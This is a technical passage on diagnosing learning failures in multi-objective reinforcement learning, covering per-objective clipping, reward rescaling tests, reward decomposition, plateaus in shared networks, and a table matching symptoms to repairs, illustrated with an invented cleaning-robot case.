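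*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports conflicting gradients in 36% to 53% of training steps on simulated control tasks. Its method, D3PO, clips each objective separately and then adds the weighted results. In the paper's example, an action has advantages of +1 and −0.9, each weighted by one half. The combined advantage is +0.05, so ordinary PPO stops learning from the action once its probability ratio passes 1.2. Under D3PO, clipping switches off only the first objective, and the second, with a weighted advantage of −0.45, still lowers the action's probability.

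Ambadkar and colleagues regard this as a useful signal that ordinary PPO discards. But the action is slightly better than average under the chosen weights, and D3PO pushes its probability back towards the limit. The same happens with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, where only the low-priority objective affects the update once clipping has removed the prioritised objective's gradient.

The evidence for late weighting is mixed. In tests by Ambadkar and colleagues on a simulated humanoid, it raised the hypervolume of the trade-offs found from 150,000 to 376,000. When Huang and colleagues tried late weighting without the rest of D3PO in two simulators, hypervolume fell from 0.316 to 0.103 in one and rose from 0.238 to 0.290 in the other.

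### Why curved combinations failed in PPO

D3PO still adds the objectives with fixed weights. Ambadkar and colleagues tried replacing the weighted sum with a curve to reach trade-offs that no weights select. They report in an appendix that none of these attempts worked reliably, but they give no figures.

One attempt used a log-sum-exp function,

(1/τ) log Σ exp(τ w_i L_i)

where L_i is the clipped score for objective i and τ controls how sharply the function favours one objective. Suppose two objectives have weighted scores of 0.1 and 0.3. At τ = 1, they get 45% and 55% of the emphasis, which is close to a plain sum. At τ = 20, they get 2% and 98%. If the scores swap places in the next batch of data, so does the emphasis. Small values of τ therefore gave no benefit, and large values made training unstable.

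The direction of the curve also needs checking. Ambadkar and colleagues wanted to favour whichever objective was doing worst. The formula does that if each L_i is a loss to be minimised, but if L_i is a score to be maximised, as in their main method, the formula favours the objective doing best.

Another attempt was based on Nash bargaining, a theory of how to divide gains fairly. It made each objective's weight proportional to 1/(V_i − n_i + δ), where V_i is the objective's estimated value, n_i is a poor reference value and δ is a small constant. An objective barely above its reference value gets a large weight, but that weight is very sensitive to errors in V_i. Ignoring δ, if V_i − n_i falls from 0.5 to 0.1 by chance, the weight rises fivefold before normalisation. Limiting the weights made training steadier but removed the property that had motivated the method.

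Ambadkar and colleagues attribute both failures to clipping. A designer chooses the clipping limit and the step size to suit updates whose strength depends on the advantages. A curve multiplies those updates by a factor that changes from batch to batch, but the limit stays fixed. When the factor is large, one step can move an action's probability far past the limit. Clipping then removes the incentive to go further, but it doesn't bring the probability back. When the factor is small, the agent barely learns from that objective.

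They also tried adding a bonus based on how far the agent was from a known better policy. The bonus was the same for every action in a given state, so it couldn't show which action would reduce that distance. A positive bonus makes whatever the agent has just done look better than average, much like the baseline of −1 in Chung and colleagues' experiment.

Smith and colleagues' gridworld agents avoided the clipping problem because they learned Q-values and used the curve only to choose between actions. Curves may still work in PPO if the training program controls them. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) combines a curve with separate clipping and a variant of PCGrad. Its method adjusts the curve's sharpness during training based on the conflict ratio, which is the share of sampled gradient pairs that conflict. This ratio is also worth logging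 in ordinary training, though a rise doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. Ambadkar and colleagues found that conflicts became more common as their agents approached the Pareto front, where improving one objective makes another worse.

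## Finding the cause by experiment and choosing a repair

A conflict ratio, like most of what a designer can log during training, suggests a cause without proving it. To find out why an agent failed, the designer has to change one part of the training and see whether the agent recovers. These experiments come after the designer has used the score comparison test to find a policy that beats the learned one under the training weights, because until then the weights themselves may be at fault.

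Each experiment needs a control group of agents with the original, failing settings and the same seeds and number of steps as the changed agents. Some of the changes below alter the rewards or the starting position during training, so the designer should test both groups with the original weights and from the normal start.

### Reading the logs

The easiest evidence to get comes from runs the designer already has. For each objective, the designer counts the rewarding events, such as deliveries or breakages, and the number of different states the agent visited, then compares these counts with those of an agent that succeeded under other weights. If the failing agent rarely receives the prioritised reward, it has explored too little. If it receives that reward as often as the successful agent did at the same stage but doesn't improve, the fault is in the update. If it visits many states and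 still earns nothing, the reward is probably hard to reach by chance.

Berseth compares the return of an agent's learned policy with the average return of its best 5% of episodes, taken either from all of training or only from the recent data that the agent can still learn from. Across his experiments, these episodes were two to three times as good as the learned policy. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game known for difficult exploration, average returns stayed near zero although the agent had produced many high-scoring episodes. A designer who looked only at the average would have blamed exploration.

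Luck also produces such a gap. If the number of items a fixed policy removes per episode is normally distributed with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, its best 5% of episodes average about ten. The designer should first measure this gap for a fixed policy, and worry only about the excess. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) describes a stricter measure, the highest return possible from what the agent has discovered. If that return is below the maximum for the task, only a lack of exploration can explain the difference. But calculating it requires a perfect planner, which is available for few real tasks.

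Tracking policy entropy over time helps to distinguish the kinds of exploration failure. If entropy falls almost to zero before the agent has met the prioritised reward more than a few times, premature certainty is likely. If entropy stays high while the agent avoids the task, deterrence is more likely, as in the grid experiment by Malegaonkar and colleagues. Entropy averaged over all states can mislead, since a robot may move at random in the corridor but always turn away from the shelf. It therefore helps to also log entropy in the states where the important choice arises.

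Raising the entropy bonus is a weak test of whether poor exploration caused a failure, because an agent that improves may have explored more or may have had an easier function to optimise. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018) warns that an agent may settle on a poor policy if it samples too few different states and actions, but also studies how entropy affects the optimisation problem.

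### Changing the start, the data or the weight

**Starting near the reward.** The designer starts half of the training episodes close to the prioritised reward, such as with the depot robot already at the right shelf, and keeps the weights, rewards and learning method fixed. If the agent then learns to succeed from the normal start too, the original problem was that it hadn't found the reward. If it succeeds only from the nearby start, it hasn't learned the route, and the designer can move the starting point back in stages. If it fails even from the nearby start, distance wasn't the main problem, and the cause may be the learning update or a penalty that still makes the attempt look worse than waiting.

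Language models allow a similar test. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model failed in all 128 attempts. They gave the model the opening of a correct solution, using the shortest opening that led to at least one success when they could find such an opening. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without this help. When tested without the help, it solved 10% more of the hard training problems than with standard training.

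In another experiment, they told the model not to repeat or refer back to the partial solution. It then did better on problems that came with a partial solution and worse on those that didn't. An agent can therefore get better at the task when given a favourable start without getting better at the real task.

**Training on a better agent's data.** The designer records episodes from a successful agent, recalculates their scores under the current reward weights, and trains a new agent on them with the same network and update rule. If the new agent succeeds, the update rule can produce the right behaviour from good data, so the problem was the failing agent's own data. Failure is less conclusive, because the recorded data may contain too few mistakes to teach the agent what to avoid. The designer can then train on the same data with the successful agent's reward weights. If that also fails,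 the method probably can't learn from recorded data. The test also requires an algorithm that can learn from another agent's actions, which ordinary PPO can't do reliably.

Relying on good data can be a poor permanent repair. Qu and colleagues found that a model trained closely on human solutions memorised them and then explored too little. When they stopped training earlier, the model could not write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions. *AgentEvolver* (2025), which used past experience to guide some of an agent's attempts, reports a milder version of this problem. Guiding more of the attempts sped up early gains but eventually suppressed exploration, and guiding half of them worked best.

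**Changing the weight in the middle of a run.** The designer makes two copies of a successful agent trained with the old weight, then continues training one with the old weight and the other with the new one. If both continue to perform well, the agent can maintain a good policy under the new weight but has trouble learning one from scratch, so raising the weight gradually should help. If only the copy with the new weight gets worse, updates under that weight are destroying the learned policy, and more exploration at the start won't solve the problem.

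The designer can also restore the old weight in a failed agent. If the agent recovers, the new weight was still causing the failure. If it doesn't, the agent may no longer act randomly enough to find the better actions, and the designer should repeat the test with a higher temperature.

A sudden change of weight makes an agent's combined Q-values wrong, so performance may dip for a while in either test. Any stored rewards also need recalculating. An agent with one Q-value per objective avoids the Q-value problem because it applies the weights afterwards.

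### Dividing every reward by the same number

In the rescaling test, the designer divides all the weighted rewards by a constant, such as 10, and trains new agents with everything else unchanged, including the temperature, entropy bonus and learning rate. Every policy's score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. As the earlier models predict, deterrence stays the same but premature certainty decreases. In the softmax example, dividing the rewards by 10 would raise the probability of trying the underrated action from 0.7% to 38%.

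Soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns Q-values and adds an entropy bonus, shows exactly what the test does. As MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write it, the policy minimises the average of

α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a)

where α sets the size of the bonus. Dividing the rewards by 10 turns this into

α log π − Q/10 = (10α log π − Q)/10

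The best policy is therefore the same as with full-size rewards and an entropy bonus ten times as large. The two versions still differ in the size of the Q-values the network must learn. SAC trains these on squared errors, so errors ten times as large produce gradients ten times as large, unless the optimiser corrects for this.

If dividing the rewards restores performance, the designer can use this difference to find the cause by training another group with full-size rewards and α multiplied by ten. If that group also performs well, the original agents had stopped exploring because their rewards were too large relative to the bonus. If only the agents with smaller rewards perform well, large values were probably disrupting the network's training, and the repair is to normalise the rewards or adjust the learning rate.

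The test doesn't suit every method:

- Under GRPO, normalisation cancels the constant, so nothing should change.
- If the program adjusts α to keep entropy at a set level, it will undo most of the effect.
- A Q-learning agent with an epsilon-greedy policy and a table of values isn't affected, provided the designer also divides the starting values by 10. Otherwise the starting values become more optimistic relative to the rewards.
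- With a curved transform, the designer must divide after applying the curve. A threshold has to shrink along with its objective.

### A cleaning robot that removed fewer spills

In an invented case, a cleaning robot earns 1 on one objective for each spill it removes and −1 on the other for each collision. With weights of (1, 1), it removes six spills and has three collisions per shift, for a return of (6, −3). The designer wants cleaner floors and raises the weight on spills to 10. Robots then trained from scratch with ten seeds average a return of (1, −1).

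At the new weights of (10, 1), the old policy scores 60 − 3 = 57 and the new one scores 10 − 1 = 9. Learning has failed, because the old policy is much better under these weights.

The designer checks the logs and finds that in the first tenth of training, the old robots removed 400 spills and the new ones removed 30. By then, the new robots' entropy near spills was almost zero. Collision avoidance is an unlikely explanation, since a higher weight on spills makes a risky attempt more worthwhile. Premature certainty fits better. The training program uses a fixed entropy bonus, so the rescaling test applies.

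The designer divides both rewards by 10, which gives weights of (1, 0.1), and trains ten more robots. The old policy now scores 5.7 and the new one 0.9, so the ranking is the same. Suppose the robots again remove six spills per shift. Then the scale of the rewards caused the problem, probably by stopping exploration. To confirm this, the designer restores the weights to (10, 1) and multiplies the entropy bonus by ten, and these robots also recover.

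Either change could fix the problem, but both leave the trained robot more random than the original settings would. The designer should lower the bonus late in training and then measure the returns again. The repaired robots should score at least 57 at weights of (10, 1), since the old policy already does.

The rescaled robots might instead still remove only one spill. They receive the same reward for removing a spill as the successful old robots and differ only in the collision penalty, which is 0.1 instead of 1. In that case, the larger penalty must have helped the old robots learn to clean, perhaps by teaching them to steer around furniture on the way to a spill.

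The next test is to change the weight in the middle of a run. The designer takes the old robots and continues training them at (1, 0.1):

- **If they still remove six spills,** the new weights can sustain good cleaning but don't teach it. The designer should begin with equal weights and lower the collision penalty once the robots can steer. To check that steering was the obstacle, the designer can also start some new robots beside a spill.
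- **If they drop to one spill,** the updates are damaging a good policy. The designer should then train on the old robots' recorded data, and look for errors in the value estimates or conflicts between the two objectives.

If the robots with rescaled rewards recover only partly, to three or four spills, the failure may have more than one cause. The designer should then keep the smaller rewards while running the other tests.

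### Seeing which objective drives a choice

Reward decomposition can narrow the search for the cause before any of these experiments are run. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each part of the reward, and the designer compares two actions part by part. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues introduced this as a way to explain an agent's decisions in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. The differences between the two actions' Q-values are called a reward difference explanation. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps only the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages.

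Suppose a cleaning robot with four objectives waits in the corridor instead of approaching a spill. Its weighted Q-values for waiting minus those for approaching are −4 for spills, +3 for collisions, +2 for battery and +0.5 for noise, so waiting scores 1.5 higher overall. Collisions and battery outweigh the loss of 4 even without noise, so the designer can focus on those two penalties. If successful robots lose much less to collisions than this one predicts, its estimate may be out of date or may reflect its own poor skill.

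MacGlashan and colleagues added a measure called influence for robots with continuous actions. It measures how much the direction of a small policy improvement would change if one part of the reward were missing. Because the combined Q-value is a weighted sum, influence is proportional to the part's weight multiplied by the slope of its Q-value with respect to the action. A reward that is large but nearly the same for every action therefore has little influence.

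They used it on a two-legged robot that had to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forwards, and the robot predicted almost no gain from moving. They suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration, so they started its weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. Over ten trials, robots trained this way made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 updates than robots with a constant weight of 1.

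This is better evidence for penalty schedules than the power-plant and SafeLife studies, because both groups ended with the same weight. But the robots with the constant weight also learned good policies eventually, so the schedule sped up learning rather than rescuing a permanently stuck agent.

Separate predictions can also expose errors in the value estimates. In a spacecraft landing task, MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that the agent's prediction of its landing reward stayed flat at the end of an episode while the actual return changed. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the reward, and the agent's observations didn't change during the wait. The prediction improved when the observations included the time since the spacecraft had stopped moving.

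A simple version of their decomposition method performed significantly worse than ordinary SAC and needed two changes to the training to match it. The predictions also apply only to the current policy. Multiplying the stored spill value by 10 shows what the robot would choose now, but not what it would learn if the designer retrained it with that weight.

More recent methods describe behaviour over several steps. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) presents a method that predicts what will happen at each future step after an action, including actions the agent wouldn't choose. This could show whether a predicted collision would happen on the robot's way to the spill or while it cleans the spill.

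In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) look for the behaviours behind an agent's trade-offs. They divide its episodes into short pieces, group similar pieces, and train new policies, each with one group left out. If leaving out a group raises one objective's return and lowers another's, the behaviour in that group probably affects the trade-off. The printed formula for scoring this effect appears to contain a misprint, because it uses the first objective's change twice, which would make the score zero whenever the weights are equal. The method starts from what a finished agent does, so it can't identify a useful behaviour the agent never tried.

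### Plateaus when objectives share a network

An agent may keep exploring and still learn one objective at a time, with long periods of almost no progress in between. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) traces such plateaus to two conditions. The objectives share parameters, so improving one can make another worse, and the agent improves slowly at anything it does badly because it gathers little useful data about it.

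They studied an agent with two situations and two actions, where a different action is correct in each situation. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of choosing correctly in each, with a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂). Under an ordinary policy gradient, J₁ changes at the rate 2a² − ab and J₂ at the rate 2b² − ab. If J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.3, the rates are about −0.003 and +0.069, so the agent improves in the situation it already handles better and gets worse in the other.

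A large weight may not reverse this. With a weight of w on the first objective, its rate becomes 2wa² − ab, so J₁ still falls if 2wa is less than b. If the prioritised objective starts at J₁ = 0.01 and the other at J₂ = 0.3, J₁ begins to rise only once the weight exceeds about 10.6. A designer could therefore multiply the weight by ten and still see the prioritised objective get worse at first, even though no penalty discourages the agent.

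Once the agent has mastered the second objective, it can take a long time to learn the first. When J₁ is 0.01 and J₂ is 0.99, the total improves about 640 times more slowly than when both are 0.5. Schaul and colleagues found that agents facing eight situations passed through more plateaus, each far longer than the one before.

They also ran control experiments that removed each condition. The plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own parameters, and also when the agent learned from uniformly random actions. This suggests a test for larger agents, in which the designer trains a separate network for each objective on the same fixed data. If each separate network learns well but a shared network stalls on the prioritised objective, interference is the likely cause. The designer also plots each run separately, because averaging over seeds can smooth out the plateaus.

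This evidence comes from very small problems. Schaul and colleagues argue that the same effect occurs in larger networks, but they did not test this. Qu and colleagues found something similar in their language model. When they added 256 easier problems to 256 hard ones, the model made faster early progress on the hard problems but levelled off lower than when it trained on only the hard ones.

In a smaller experiment that paired a hard problem with an easy one, a closely related easy problem helped learning slightly, while an unrelated one of similar difficulty slowed it considerably. These were separate problems with the same kind of reward for correctness, so the result applies to several objectives only by analogy.

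Standard exploration repairs didn't help there. An entropy bonus made the model's choices increasingly random without making more of the hard problems solvable. Rewarding the model for at least one success in several attempts also failed, because a group of attempts with no success still gives no signal. The partial solutions worked better because they produced some successes to learn from.

### Exploring for several objectives

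Some exploration methods look for a range of trade-offs instead of a single one. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* describes a method that gives each action an optimistic estimate on every objective and favours actions that could add most to the hypervolume of the policies found so far. An action can then be worth trying even if its current weighted score is poor.

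Felten, Danoy and colleagues (2022), in *Metaheuristics-based Exploration Strategies for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed search strategies from optimisation research. All of their strategies beat epsilon-greedy methods on Deep Sea Treasure and a harder version of it. However, the experiments tested how well agents find many trade-offs in a small environment, so they don't show that the same strategies would help a robot with one set of objective weights, or a neural network that fails to learn from good episodes.

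In *Model-based multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Wiering, Withagen and Drugan separate exploration from learning more clearly. Their agent builds a model of its environment and then calculates the Pareto-optimal policies from it. If the model is accurate, the calculation finds all of them, so a missing policy points to a gap or an error in the model. A designer could use this to check whether an agent has explored a small environment enough, but the calculation may be impractical in a large one.

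Better exploration can also reveal another fault. When Berseth added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, returns improved, but the gap between the returns of the best episodes and those of the learned policy widened. The designer should repeat the comparison after any exploration repair, since the update may now be the main limit on performance.

### Matching the symptom to a repair

The table starts with the specification check and ends with faults that occur only in certain methods. A symptom can have several causes, so the test in the third column should come before the repair.

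| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learned policy outscores every reference policy | Specification fault | Score comparison with several reference policies | Change the weights, discount factor or scalarisation |
| Entropy falls before the agent has met the prioritised reward often | Premature certainty | Divide all rewards by 10, then try a larger entropy bonus instead | Smaller rewards, or a higher temperature or bonus |
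| The agent avoids the task but its entropy stays high | Deterrence | Lower the penalty in the middle of a run and count attempts | Penalty schedule or a more skilled starting policy |
| The agent visits many states but rarely meets the reward | Reward too hard to reach by chance | Start some episodes near the reward | Move the start back in stages, or add potential-based shaping |
| Good episodes are common but the policy doesn't improve | Update failure | Train on a better agent's data | Correct the value estimates, reward scale or learning rate |
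| A good policy gets worse after the weight changes | Updates under the new weight damage it | Continue a copy with the old weight | Smaller updates or a more gradual change |
| One objective improves while the prioritised one stalls | Interference in a shared network | Train separate networks on the same fixed data | Separate networks, more varied data or one-sided projection |
| More exploration makes a curved utility function's results worse | Value function interference | Vary ε and use a fixed tie-breaking rule | Learn return distributions, or convert rewards to utility first |
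| Learning stalls under a threshold | The agent can't see small improvements | Round the estimates without changing the best policy | Adjust the threshold or use a smoother transform |
| Changing a language model's weights has little effect | Normalisation cancels the weights | Compare each weight multiplied by its reward's standard deviation | Normalise rewards separately or make the easy reward conditional |
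| A reward falls steadily after whitening | Whitening has reversed its weight | Check the inversion index and the sign of each weight | Merge near-identical rewards or stop whitening |
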